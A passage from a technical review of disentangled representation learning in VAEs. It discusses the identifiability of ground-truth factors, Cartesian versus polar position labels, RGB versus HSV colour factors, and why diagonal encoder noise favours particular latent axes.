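The theorem concerns arbitrary generators, so it does not show what happens when models are trained on the datasets researchers use. In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven datasets. Four were existing datasets, including dSprites and 3D Shapes, and three were variants of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. They trained each method on each dataset with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine chance elements of a run such as the network's initial weights. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same network architecture and ten latents. They used six scores, including MIG and DCI disentanglement, to compare the latents with the designers' factors.

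On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Seed and penalty strength together therefore mattered more than the method, and in many cases a lucky run with a bad setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. Locatello and colleagues reached the same conclusion in an extended version of the study, published the following year, with more than 14,000 models and eight datasets.

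The researchers also could not pick out the good runs without labels, because quantities that don't require labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the scores. They then tested whether settings that scored well in one situation would work in another by comparing them with randomly chosen models.

| Where the chosen setting had scored well | How often it matched or beat a random model |
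|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

The labels needed to choose a model reliably come from the dataset's designer. A researcher who trains 50 models without labels and then keeps the one with the best MIG has still used the designer's factor set.

These experiments are consistent with the theorem but do not test it. Results could vary with the random seed because several factor sets fit the data equally well, or because training sometimes goes badly. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations because they compare every model with only one factor set, so a low score does not show whether the latents match another set. The latents were also less independent than the methods are designed to make them. Stronger penalties generally reduced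 the dependence between the randomly drawn latent values, but for most methods they increased the dependence between the means, which researchers normally use as the representation.

### Labels that say what stayed the same

A little supervision might help where unlabelled images are not enough. Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, studied labels that indicate only which factor two images share. In their main example, each pair of images shows the same car from two viewpoints, and nobody records the viewpoints. The encoder returns one code for the car and another for the viewpoint.

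The labels determine the car code. Training can require both images in a pair to have the same car code, which keeps information about the viewpoint out of it. Different cars must still get different codes, or the decoder could not reconstruct their images.

The data do not determine the viewpoint code. Suppose two cars are equally common and each appears equally often from every angle between −180 and 180 degrees. An encoder could record the correct angle for one car and reverse its sign for the other. The code is then uniformly distributed for both cars, so it is independent of the car. Reconstruction is also perfect, because the decoder receives the car code and can undo the reversal. The error appears only when the viewpoint code of one car is combined with the car code of the other. A view from 30 degrees to the left then becomes a view from 30 degrees to the right. Szabó and colleagues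 call this the reference ambiguity, since each car has its own frame of reference. They proved that it can arise whenever at least two values of the unlabelled factor are equally likely, because an encoder can swap those values for some cars and not for others.

In practice, the ambiguity appeared only sometimes. Szabó and colleagues trained models on about 3,000 computer-generated cars, each seen from 24 directions. The viewpoint always transferred correctly from one car to another when the background was white, and usually did when the backgrounds were photographs. Something other than the labels must have favoured a common frame of reference on the plain images. Why training often succeeds in this way is a separate question from what the labels guarantee.

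The example also shows that "viewpoint" involves a convention, which is easy to miss because cars have fronts that give people an obvious way to line up their angles. For a vase and a teapot, somebody would have to decide which view of one corresponds to which view of the other.

### Undetermined is not the same as unreal

The impossibility theorem proves that the distribution of unlabelled data does not determine the ground-truth factors, even with the assumption that they are independent. It does not prove that the factors are a fiction. Locatello and colleagues begin with a generative model and speak of solutions that match the "true" one. Their claim that the right model cannot be identified from the data presupposes that there is a right model.

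A simpler case from Hyvärinen and colleagues shows that data can fail to determine a fact about the process that generated them. A computer program simulates each coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it reports heads if the number is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a program with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 4 both give heads 69% of the time. We cannot tell from any number of tosses which of the two programs produced them, even though the program uses one specific pair of values.

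The theorem does not support realists either, because its proof would work equally well if f(z) were the true factors and z the alternative. Only evidence of another kind, such as the separately movable joints of the robotic arm in MPI3D, can show whether a true set exists. The alternative factors predict the same collection of photographs, but none of them corresponds to a single joint.

Even when the data determine the factors, those factors may still reflect a choice by the dataset's designer. Linear ICA recovers x and y from positions on a square because the designer aligned the sides of the square with those axes. If the designer had spread the same shapes over a square rotated by 45 degrees, linear ICA would have recovered the diagonal axes equally well.

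## Position in Cartesian and polar coordinates

According to *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), Cartesian and polar coordinates are equally valid descriptions of a ball's position on a field unless a further assumption, such as independence, favours one of them. Three experiments compared the two kinds of coordinates on trained models. One used the coordinate labels during training, which changed what the model learned, while the other two applied them only afterwards.

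### Steering a model with coarse labels

Models trained without labels had already tended to represent position in Cartesian coordinates. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a VAE trained on a simple two-dimensional dataset learned position latents aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) used images of a soft-edged white spot on a black canvas. A β-VAE with β = 150 represented the spot's position in two latents, while an ordinary VAE spread it over four.

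In *WeLa-VAE*, Margonis, Davvetas and Klampanos (2020) tried to obtain polar latents from the same kind of image. They generated 25 versions of a white blob at each of the 4,096 positions on a 64 × 64 canvas, for a total of 102,400 images. The ground-truth factors were x and y.

For comparison, they first trained a β-TCVAE with five latents and no labels, running the training 50 times from different random starting weights. This variant of the VAE, from Chen and colleagues, adds a penalty on total correlation, a measure of how dependent the latents are on one another. The best run used one latent for x and one for y, and left the other three unused. The worst run mixed the coordinates and spread them over three latents.

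To steer training towards polar coordinates, Margonis and colleagues attached two coarse labels to each image. Taking the top left corner as the origin, they divided the canvas into p regions by angle and, separately, into p regions by distance. The labels indicate which region of each kind contains the centre of the blob. With p = 2, they indicate only whether the blob is near or far and whether its angle is small or large. The team tried every p from 2 to 8.

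In their model, the WeLa-VAE, the encoder receives the image x together with its labels ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and the decoder has to reconstruct all three from the same latents. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] + γ Σ_j E[log p(ℓ_j | z)] − KL(q(z | x, ℓ) ‖ p(z)) − β · KL(q(z) ‖ Π_k q(z_k)).

The first and third terms are those of an ordinary VAE. The second rewards the decoder for predicting the right regions, and its weight γ, between 500 and 2,000, keeps the few label entries from being outweighed by the 4,096 pixels. The last term penalizes total correlation by comparing q(z), the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset, with the distribution they would have if independent.

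Margonis and colleagues expected the labels to favour latents that encode distance and angle. The formula does not guarantee this, since a decoder could also compute the right regions from x and y. The independence penalty may even discourage such latents, because the blob's positions fill a square, where distance and angle from a corner depend on each other.

### Measuring a polar representation

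The usual disentanglement scores would have been misleading here, since even a perfectly polar model can score 0 against x and y.

Margonis and colleagues therefore devised their own measure, which converts the latents back into a position. It rescales one latent to run from 0 to 90 degrees and another to run from 0 to 90.5 pixels, the length of the canvas's diagonal. Treating these as an angle φ and a distance d, it places the blob at (d cos φ, d sin φ). The error is the squared distance in pixels between that point and the true position, averaged over all images. Nobody knows beforehand which latent represents which quantity, or whether it rises or falls as that quantity increases, so the procedure tries every combination and keeps the lowest error.

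They could instead have calculated the distance and angle for every image and applied a standard score to those. Their measure has the advantage that its errors are in pixels, so a reader can judge how large they are.

| Regions per label | Lowest error in 50 runs | Mean of the best 5 runs | Mean of all 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 239.76 | 286.14 | 435.68 |
| 2 | 83.47 | 94.30 | 255.28 |
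| 3 | 40.28 | 295.24 | 824.88 |
| 4 | 95.80 | 348.86 | 751.90 |
| 5 | 176.04 | 449.22 | 797.66 |
| 6 | 179.52 | 315.62 | 711.45 |
| 7 | 190.44 | 352.51 | 686.62 |
| 8 | 160.74 | 275.18 | 659.80 |

The lowest error, 40.28, came from labels with three regions. It corresponds to a typical miss of about 6 pixels, against about 15 for the best model without labels. But this was one lucky run. The best five runs with three regions averaged 295.24, so the other four must have averaged about 359, which is worse than the average of the best five runs without labels. All 50 runs with three regions averaged 824.88, nearly double the mean without labels. Guessing the middle of the canvas for every blob would give an error of about 683.

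The results with two-region labels are much better evidence that steering works. The model trained on them did better than the unlabelled model in every column, and its five best runs were about equally good. Finer labels did not help, even though the best model at every p classified the regions with at least 99% accuracy. A model can evidently identify a blob's region without using distance and angle as its latents.

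A low polar error also can't distinguish a polar representation from Cartesian axes rotated by 45 degrees. Latents equal to x and y would have an error of about 655, which does separate them from polar latents, but latents along the canvas's two diagonals would have an error of only about 47. Moving along the diagonal from the top left corner changes only the distance, and moving perpendicular to it changes mainly the angle, so diagonal axes approximate polar ones fairly well.

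The evidence for that distinction is visual. Margonis and colleagues drew maps of how each latent varied with the blob's position. They judged some of the labelled models to be clearly polar, but none of the unlabelled ones.

The comparison also changed the number of latents. The unlabelled model had five and the labelled ones had two, because extra latents led to entangled results. A two-latent model without labels would have shown how much of the improvement came from matching the number of latents to the number of factors. Labels for horizontal and vertical bands would have shown whether coarse labels can steer a model towards Cartesian coordinates as well as towards polar ones. These checks would be quick to run, since the public code for *WeLa-VAE* trains its models in about five minutes on an ordinary processor. The encoder also takes the labels as input, so it needs them for every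 new image.

### Where to put the origin

Margonis and colleagues measured their polar labels from the top left corner, but they could have chosen another origin. Moving the origin of Cartesian coordinates only adds a constant to x and y, which does not affect any common disentanglement score, whereas moving a polar origin changes the factors themselves. There are therefore infinitely many sets of polar factors, one for each origin. For example, blobs at (48, 14) and (30, 40) are both 50 pixels from the top left corner, so they differ only in angle. Measured from the centre of the canvas, they are about 24 and 8 pixels away, so they differ in distance as well.

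The corner is a convenient origin because all angles measured from it lie between 0 and 90 degrees, a range that a single latent can represent without a break. Angles measured from the centre cover a full circle, so a single latent has to jump from one end of its range to the other at some angle. The VAE in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* seems to have avoided such a jump when it learned rotation, by using two latents that resembled the cosine and sine of the angle. A two-latent model of distance and angle from the centre couldn't do this, because it would have only one latent for the angle. The success with the corner therefore doesn't show that the same labels would work from another origin.

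### Labels the model never receives

Wu and Wang (2020), in *Disentangling Action Sequences*, also switched from Cartesian to polar labels, but they did not train on them. In their first dataset, a horizontal rectangle of 11 by 5 pixels appears at 40 × 40 positions on a 64 × 64 canvas, with x and y as the ground-truth factors. In the second, polar coordinates determine the positions. The third uses x and y again but rotates the rectangle by 45 degrees. They trained a β-VAE with β = 50 on each dataset and plotted how its latents related to position.

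After the switch to polar coordinates, one latent still followed horizontal movement and the other vertical movement. Turning the rectangle turned the learned axes with it, although the labels were the same as in the first dataset. In all three cases, one latent followed movement along the rectangle's long side and the other movement perpendicular to it. Wu and Wang conclude that such models find the ground-truth factors "by accident", when the designer's axes happen to match the object's.

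An evaluator who looked only at scores would miss this regularity. If the latents followed the rectangle's sides exactly, the first model would score 1 on DCI disentanglement against x and y and the third would score 0, even though both learned the same thing relative to the rectangle.

According to the paper, the polar system determined the rectangle's positions in the polar dataset, not just their labels. If the rectangle therefore appeared at points on rings and rays, the model trained on different images, and the unchanged axes are evidence that the rectangle's shape mattered more than the layout of its positions. If only the labels differed, the axes would have stayed the same apart from chance differences in training, because a β-VAE never receives the labels.

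The turned rectangle is the more informative test in either case. In the first dataset, the rectangle's long side lies along the x axis, so the latents could have been following either the side or the axis. Turning the rectangle separates these two explanations. Wu and Wang show these results only as plots, without scores, so it's hard to say how regularly the pattern appears. This matters because the random seed made a large difference in experiments by Locatello and colleagues and by Margonis and colleagues.

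The object's shape also can't fully explain why training favours particular axes. The blob in *WeLa-VAE* had no long side, and the best unlabelled run still separated x from y. A later section covers this question.

### A latent for speed

The third experiment concerned velocity instead of position and changed only the labels used for scoring. In the doctoral dissertation *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling* (2023), Vafaii studied optic flow, the pattern of motion that reaches the eye when an observer or the things around it move. The conference paper *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, by Vafaii, Yates and Butts, describes the same experiment.

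In the simulation, an observer moves in front of a wall with its gaze fixed on one point of it, while a single object moves independently. Each sample is a 17 × 17 grid of arrows that give the speed and direction of motion at each place in the visual field. Eleven factors determine it:

- two coordinates for the point on the wall;
- three for the observer's velocity;
- six for the object's position and velocity.

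Vafaii and colleagues generated 750,000 samples and used 600,000 of them to train a hierarchical VAE, which arranges its latents in groups that depend on one another. The model had 420 latents in 21 groups and received no labels.

The designers described the observer's velocity by its components along three perpendicular axes. At least one latent had equally high mutual information with all three, so it looked badly entangled, with a DCI disentanglement score (D_i) of about 0.38. When Vafaii and colleagues converted the velocity to polar coordinates, they found that this latent varied with the observer's speed but not its direction. Its score rose to about 0.81, though the model and data had not changed.

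Both numbers fit the formula for D_i. With 11 factors, a latent that is equally important for three of them and useless for the rest scores 1 − log₁₁3, or 0.54. The reported 0.38 is lower, so the latent was probably also slightly useful for the other eight factors. The same effect would explain why the polar score was below 1.

This latent's score clearly depends on the labels, but the result concerns one latent, not the whole model. Other latents may have tracked single Cartesian components, and their scores would have fallen under the polar labels. Some evidence suggests that the model encoded both Cartesian and polar descriptions. A linear regression on all 420 latents recovered the Cartesian components of the observer's velocity almost perfectly, and a single latent encoded speed. With 420 latents for 11 factors, a model can represent more than one factor set, so it may not have learned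 just one.

Vafaii concludes that disentanglement "cannot be considered an inherent property of objective reality" and depends heavily on which factors researchers choose in advance. The speed latent directly supports the second claim, and Wu and Wang's rectangles also suggest it. The first claim goes further than the experiment shows. One factor set may be better than the other for some reason the score doesn't measure, in which case a low score against it would indicate a real fault.

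Vafaii suggests that polar coordinates may be more relevant to an animal's behaviour, and possibly to how its brain represents motion, because a moving animal chooses a direction and a speed rather than grid coordinates. On this view, the latent for speed was right and the Cartesian labels were badly chosen.

The suggestion is plausible for an animal's own movement, but it makes the factors depend on the particular body. A machine with one motor for each axis, such as a plotter that moves a pen across paper, controls x and y separately, so by the same argument its factors would be Cartesian. Vafaii offers the idea tentatively. The study used recordings from 141 neurons in area MT, a motion-processing part of the macaque brain, to compare model architectures. The same recordings might help to test the idea, if they showed whether single neurons correspond more closely to a latent for speed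 or to latents for the separate components.

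## Colour as RGB channels or as hue

Colour can be described in different coordinate systems, much as a position can be given in Cartesian or polar coordinates. A screen mixes each colour from red, green and blue light (RGB), and the three amounts work like x, y and z coordinates in a cube. Graphics software can also describe the same colour by hue, saturation and value (HSV), where hue is an angle.

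### Converting one into the other

Let each channel run from 0 to 1. Value is the largest of the three channels. Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest channels, divided by the largest. Hue is a position on a circle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. When red is the largest channel,

H = 60° × (G − B) / (max − min),

and a negative result needs another 360 degrees. Similar formulas cover colours in which green or blue is largest.

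| Colour | R, G, B | Hue | Saturation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| Orange | 1, 0.5, 0 | 30° | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 60° | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0, 1, 0 | 120° | 1 | 1 |
| Dark red | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0° | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pink | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0° | 0.5 | 1 |

Going from red to green changes two numbers in RGB but only one in HSV, so a latent that tracks hue looks entangled to an evaluator who lists R, G and B as the factors. *The Latent Color Subspace* (Pach, Bader et al., 2026) lists twelve evenly spaced, fully saturated hues as test colours for an image generator. Each RGB channel is at full strength in five of these hues, at half strength in two and off in five, so a latent equal to hue carries 1.48 bits of information about each channel. If mutual information is the importance measure, the latent's normalised importance is ⅓ for each channel and its DCI disentanglement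 is 0, even though it determines all three channels exactly.

With a linear probe, the score depends on where the hue scale starts, as it did for the polar angle. If hue varies continuously and the scale starts at red, the red channel has no linear relation to hue, while green and blue have equally strong ones. The row becomes (0, ½, ½), which scores 0.37. Starting the scale at orange instead gives 0.09. This matters in practice because some work, including the *Supplementary Material for Lost in Latent Space*, computes DCI from linear coefficients.

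The reverse mismatch, where the ground-truth factor is hue but the model encodes RGB channels, has little effect on the scores, as when two latents shared one position factor. A model of 3D Shapes with three latents for the red, green and blue of the wall, and one for each of the other five factors, would still have a DCI disentanglement of 1. Only completeness would fall, to about 0.47 for wall hue.

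### When the colours favour one system

RGB and HSV can differ in how well they describe a dataset. 3D Shapes defines its colours in HSV and varies only the hue of each surface. At full saturation and value, one RGB channel is always 1 and another is always 0, so the RGB values trace a closed path along six edges of the colour cube, from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. White, grey and brown never occur. Changing only the red channel of an orange never produces another colour in the dataset. R, G and B are a poor factor set for these images because they use three strongly dependent numbers to describe a single degree of freedom.

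This limits the freedom to choose factors, and the limit comes from the images, not the labels. But the designers caused it by deciding which colours to include. Color-dSprites instead uses every combination of eight levels per RGB channel, which makes R, G and B independent. Hue is undefined for eight of its 512 colours, the greys from black to white.

Independence would still not settle the matter if the colours filled the RGB cube evenly. Converting that even spread into HSV gives the density

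p(H, S, V) = (1/360) · 2S · 3V².

The last two terms reflect the small number of colours that are nearly grey or nearly black. Since the density is a product of one function for each coordinate, hue, saturation and value are independent too. But if a designer spreads colours evenly over hue, saturation and value, the red, green and blue channels are not independent, because dark colours become common and all three channels are low in a dark colour.

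| Colours in the dataset | R, G, B | Hue, saturation, value |
|---|---|---|
| Hue varies alone | dependent | one varying factor |
| RGB cube filled evenly | independent | independent |
| HSV ranges filled evenly | dependent | independent |

### Converting the images before training

In *SCAN*, Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017) chose a colour system before training. They wanted a β-VAE to learn visual properties that a second network could attach to words. Their images came from DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D environment, and showed a room with one object in it. The wall, floor and object each had one of 16 colours.

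The β-VAE had difficulty separating these colour factors when trained on RGB frames. Higgins and colleagues believed it needs pixels to change smoothly as a factor changes. Each RGB channel rises, stays level, falls and stays level again along the hue circle, whereas the hue channel of an HSV image only increases. The researchers therefore converted every frame to HSV before training, and the model learned one latent for each surface's hue and another for its brightness.

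They describe the improvement only qualitatively, so its size and reliability are unclear. Their experiment still shows how a preference for hue can enter without labels, since the β-VAE received hue as a ready-made channel and its loss compared images after the same conversion.

The model still got some colours wrong, such as reconstructing red floors as magenta. Higgins and colleagues suspected that this happened because the single latent for hue has to cut the hue circle somewhere and had put red and magenta at opposite ends. The conversion to HSV may have influenced where the cut fell, because the hue channel starts and ends at red. Red and magenta differ in only one RGB channel, but they are five sixths of the hue scale apart in HSV.

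A model could avoid the cut by using two latents for hue, as with rotation, but its completeness score would then be lower even though it represents the circle correctly.

### Changing only the target

The experiment with *SCAN* changed both the images the model received and the images it had to reproduce. In *Leveraging Color Channel Independence for Improved Unsupervised Object Detection*, Jäckl, Metz and colleagues (2024) changed only the images to be reproduced. They trained Slot Attention, a method that divides a scene among several "slots", ideally with one object in each. The input was always RGB, but the model had to reconstruct the scene in RGB, HSV or CIELAB, a colour system designed so that distances between colours match the differences people see.

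The experiments used two datasets of computer-generated objects. Clevr has simple shapes on a grey background, and ClevrTex adds realistic textures. The scores below, averaged over six random seeds, measure how well the slots matched the true objects, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

| Colour system of the target | Clevr | ClevrTex |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | 94.1 | 71.7 |
| CIELAB | 95.0 | 73.1 |
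| HSV | 43.8 | 86.7 |
| Greyscale | 87.6 | 63.6 |

The HSV target was much worse than RGB on Clevr and much better on ClevrTex. Jäckl and colleagues suspect that the jump in the hue scale disrupted the slots on Clevr, where they divided the scenes into stripes. On ClevrTex, where one object can contain many colours, the jump may matter less. The three RGB channels rise and fall together with brightness in natural images, so an RGB target mostly rewards getting the brightness right. An HSV target gives hue and saturation more weight. Adding saturation alone to the RGB target avoided the jump and raised the average score on all five datasets in the study, though only slightly on Clevr.

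The study measured how well models find objects, which is a different task from separating hue from saturation. Changing the colour system changed the results by as much as 50 points even though the encoder's input stayed the same, because the colour system determines which errors the loss penalizes most. Neither system was better for images in general.

### Whether a model can know which system is wanted

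In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) use colour to illustrate a limit on learning without labels. They argue that a model cannot determine whether someone wants RGB or HSV without being told. They are more optimistic about excluding descriptions hardly anyone would want, because people share general biases about what counts as a simple change.

They tested this idea on a model of 3D Shapes with one latent for wall colour and another for floor colour. They rotated the two latent axes together and moved along one of them in small steps, using a neural network trained on photographs to measure how much the image changed at each step. The total change reached a local minimum whenever the axes lined up with pure wall colour and pure floor colour. The two latents had a Gaussian distribution, so statistical independence could not have distinguished these axes from rotated ones.

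Zhu and colleagues used the measure to choose models without labels, applying it to 1,800 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the ranking by DCI disentanglement, and 0.72 among models with more than four active latents. A preference for simple visual changes thus tends to match the designers' factors. But the experiment on 3D Shapes separates one surface from another, and dSprites has no colours except white, so neither result supports hue over RGB.

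### Colour inside an image generator

The strongest recent evidence for hue comes from FLUX.1 [Dev], a text-to-image model that was not trained to separate colour factors. It works on the latents of a VAE, whose decoder turns them into an image. Pach and colleagues used the VAE to encode 400 solid-colour images spread evenly over HSV. They averaged the latents within each image and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

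Three directions accounted for 100% of the variance. The first ran from dark to light. The other two formed a plane in which the hues made a circle, with greys in the middle and saturated colours farther out. Pach and colleagues compare this to HSL, which is like HSV but replaces value with lightness, the average of the largest and smallest RGB channels. They found a similar arrangement in the VAEs of three other image generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2.

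The choice of test colours explains part of this result. The same analysis, applied without a neural network to the raw RGB values of colours spread evenly over HSV, gives a first direction that runs from black to white and accounts for 73% of the variance. The other two directions form a plane of hues and account for about 14% each. If the colours fill the RGB cube evenly instead, all directions have equal variance and the analysis does not favour the line from black to white. An encoder that only copied RGB into three of its directions would therefore produce much the same picture from these 400 colours.

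The arrangement of colours in the latent space could show whether it follows RGB or HSL. In the RGB cube, pure red is one third of the way from black to white and yellow is two thirds of the way, while in HSL both are halfway. Pach and colleagues assume the HSL shape when they convert latents into colours, but the conversion is only approximate. On pictures of plain walls, the average error was 7 on a standard scale of perceived difference, where 1 is barely visible. Fitting a linear map from RGB to the same latents would show whether HSL describes them better.

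Even a perfect circle of hues would not make hue one of the model's factors. Hue and saturation are the angle around the plane's centre and the distance from it, but two perpendicular axes describe the same plane, so this is again a choice between polar and Cartesian coordinates. Pach and colleagues tried both when they changed the colours of images during generation. Shifting all the latents by the same amount could destroy texture if done too late, while changing hue, saturation and lightness had little effect if done too early. A mixture of the two worked best. On plain images, its average hue error was 8 degrees, compared with 24 degrees when they named the colour in the prompt. This is good evidence that the generator uses the three-dimensional space, but not that it uses a particular set of axes.

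Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) tested pretrained vision models on hue, saturation and brightness in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*. They trained a small probe to predict one of these properties from a model's representation, changed another property of the image, and measured how much the prediction worsened. DINO, a model trained without labels, consistently separated the three properties. I-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of an image, and a vision transformer trained on labelled images both did poorly.

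These differences show that training on photographs does not always produce representations that separate hue, saturation and brightness. They cannot show that DINO separates these factors better than others, since the test did not include red, green and blue. Plachouras and colleagues call their factors "toy" examples and say that they don't mean to prescribe which ones to evaluate. The cut in the hue circle also affects another of their tests, in which a probe has to recover how far they shifted the hue, from −0.5 to 0.5 of a full turn, even though those two extremes produce the same image.

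### Whether people have fixed colour axes

If human biases are to guide the choice, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, it matters whether people perceive colour along fixed axes. Psychologists call dimensions separable if people can easily judge one at a time, as with size and brightness, and integral if people perceive them as a whole, as with saturation and lightness. Bimler, Izmailov and Paramei (2013), in *Processing bimodal stimuli*, explain that slanted combinations of integral dimensions are as good as the originals, because the perceived differences between stimuli stay the same. They quote Wendell Garner, who wrote in 1974 that such "[d]imensions exist for the experimenter".

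*The Structure of Integral Dimensions* (Jones and Goldstone, 2013) cites several later experiments, including one by Melara, Marks and Potts (1993), which found that people classify or discriminate stimuli more easily along certain axes, including brightness and saturation, than along rotated ones. This advantage is evidence against complete freedom in choosing axes, but Jones and Goldstone describe the underlying representations as weak, and some psychologists consider them secondary to the perception of colour as a whole.

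Jones and Goldstone's own experiment concerned the angles between axes. Sixty-three students learned to sort purple-blue patches into two categories that differed along one direction in the plane of brightness and saturation. They then sorted patches along a second direction, and were right 81% of the time when it was perpendicular to the first and 75% of the time when it was at 60 degrees but statistically uncorrelated with the first. So it helped them more for the directions to be perpendicular than uncorrelated. This suggests that perceived colour has a geometry, which would rule out factor sets that bend or skew it. However, the students could learn slanted axes, so the geometry doesn't determine how the axes should be rotated.

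Evidence from human perception does not clearly support hue and saturation either. When Bimler and colleagues asked five people to rate the differences between coloured bars, the analysis produced a red–green axis, a blue–yellow axis and one separating white from the colours. These are closer to Cartesian coordinates for the plane of hues than to polar ones. But the experimenters used only red, green, blue, yellow and white bars, which are the colours at the ends of those axes, so a wider range of colours might have given a different result.

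## Why trained models often match the designer's factors

VAEs trained without labels often separate the designer's factors, even though infinitely many other factor sets fit the same images equally well. Something in training must therefore make some sets more likely than others. Researchers have traced much of this bias to two ordinary parts of a VAE, the noise in its latents and the loss that compares images pixel by pixel.

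### Noise and neighbours

The Kullback–Leibler penalty is smallest when the encoder's bell curves are wide and centred near zero, so it pushes the curves of different images to overlap. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* explains that when two images' curves overlap, a value drawn for one could also have come from the other, so the decoder will sometimes rebuild the wrong image. This mistake adds little to the reconstruction error if the two images have similar pixels, and a lot if they don't. The loss is therefore lowest when neighbours in latent space look alike. Raising β widens the curves and makes these mistakes more common.

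The white-spot experiment showed this effect. In the β-VAE, a small step along either position latent always moved the spot a little. In the ordinary VAE, whose curves overlapped less, the spot jumped at certain places in the latent space, and reconstructions near the jumps sometimes contained two spots.

Confusion between neighbours explains why latents vary smoothly with position, but not why one latent should track x and another y, because neighbours remain neighbours when all the latents rotate together.

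### Why the noise favours certain axes

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, found an explanation for this match in the encoder's diagonal covariance, a restriction that programmers usually accept because it keeps the computation simple. It makes the random draws for different latents independent, so with two latents the noise forms an ellipse whose axes must lie along the latent axes. If the encoder could also tilt the ellipse, it could compensate for any rotation of the latents, so every rotation would give the same loss.

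Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect of the restriction with a decoder that turns two latents, p and q, into three outputs: 4p + q, −3p + q and 5p − q. Raising p by 1 changes the outputs by 4, −3 and 5, and the squares of these changes add up to 50. For q the sum is only 3. If the noise in the two latents has variances σ_p² and σ_q², the average squared error it causes is

50σ_p² + 3σ_q².

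The encoder cannot remove the noise, because the penalty grows as the noise shrinks. When the noise is small, keeping the penalty constant means keeping the product σ_pσ_q constant. If that product is 1, the error is lowest when its two terms are equal, which requires giving p much less noise than q. The error is then 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5.

If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to keep producing the same outputs, the sums of squares become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4. Both latents now have large effects on the output, so neither can tolerate much noise.

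The same reasoning works for any pair of latents. An arrow can represent the direction and amount by which each latent changes the output. The lowest error is proportional to the product of the two arrows' lengths. Rotating the latents changes the lengths and the angle between the arrows, but not the area of the parallelogram they span. The product of the lengths equals that area if the arrows are perpendicular and exceeds it otherwise, so the best rotation makes them perpendicular. In the example, they were almost perpendicular before the rotation. Turning the original latents by about 5 degrees in the right direction would have lowered the error from 24.5 to 23.2.

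Real decoders are nonlinear, so Rolínek and colleagues proved their result for a linear approximation around each image. They compare the result to principal component analysis, whose directions are also perpendicular. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the latents of a linear VAE line up with the principal components themselves.

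To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained several models on dSprites, including a β-VAE whose encoder noise did not have to align with the latent axes. They measured how far each decoder's directions were from perpendicular, on a scale where 0 means exactly perpendicular and a random decoder scores 1.86. They measured disentanglement with a variant of MIG.

| Model | Distance from perpendicular | Disentanglement score |
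|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary VAE | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| β-VAE with tilted noise allowed | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 1.62 | 0.09 |

Allowing tilted noise removed most of the β-VAE's advantage, which is good evidence that the restriction to untilted noise matters. But even the standard β-VAE was far from perpendicular, and its score was low.

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, offers a reason why the effect is unreliable. For an encoder with Gaussian noise, the best covariance Σ for an image satisfies

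Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) · E[JᵀJ − C].

I is the identity matrix, J contains the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latents, C depends on the decoder's curvature and the reconstruction error, and s² is the variance the model assumes for each pixel. JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when the decoder's directions are perpendicular. Restricting the encoder to a diagonal Σ therefore pushes the right-hand side toward being diagonal too. But this constrains only JᵀJ and C together, averaged over the noise, so the decoder's directions may still not be perpendicular at particular points. According to Allen, a larger β helps because it widens the noise, so the average covers more of the latent space. In Allen's runs on dSprites, MIG broadly rose with β when Σ was restricted to be diagonal and showed no clear trend when it wasn't.

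### Blobs with and without a long side

A simple image shows which axes this mechanism selects. Consider a soft-edged, elongated blob whose brightness is

exp(−u²/2a² − v²/2b²),

where u is the distance from its centre along the long side, v is the distance across it, and a and b are its widths in those directions. Moving the blob a short distance s along its long side changes the brightness at each point by about s · u/a² times the brightness there. Squaring these changes and adding them up over the image gives E · s²/2a², where E is the sum of the squared brightness. For a shift of s along the blob and t across it, the total is

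(E/2) · (s²/a² + t²/b²).

The squared change is thus proportional to the squared shift divided by the squared width in that direction. Positive and negative contributions cancel, so no term contains s times t. Movements along the blob and across it therefore change the pixels in perpendicular directions.

If a is 6 pixels and b is 3, a shift across the blob changes the image four times as much as an equal shift along it. Noise causes the least error when the latents align with the blob's axes. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees multiplies that error by (a² + b²)/2ab, which is 1.25 here. The axes with the lowest error depend on the object's shape, whatever coordinates the designer used for its position. This fits Wu and Wang's finding that the learned axes turned with the rectangle.

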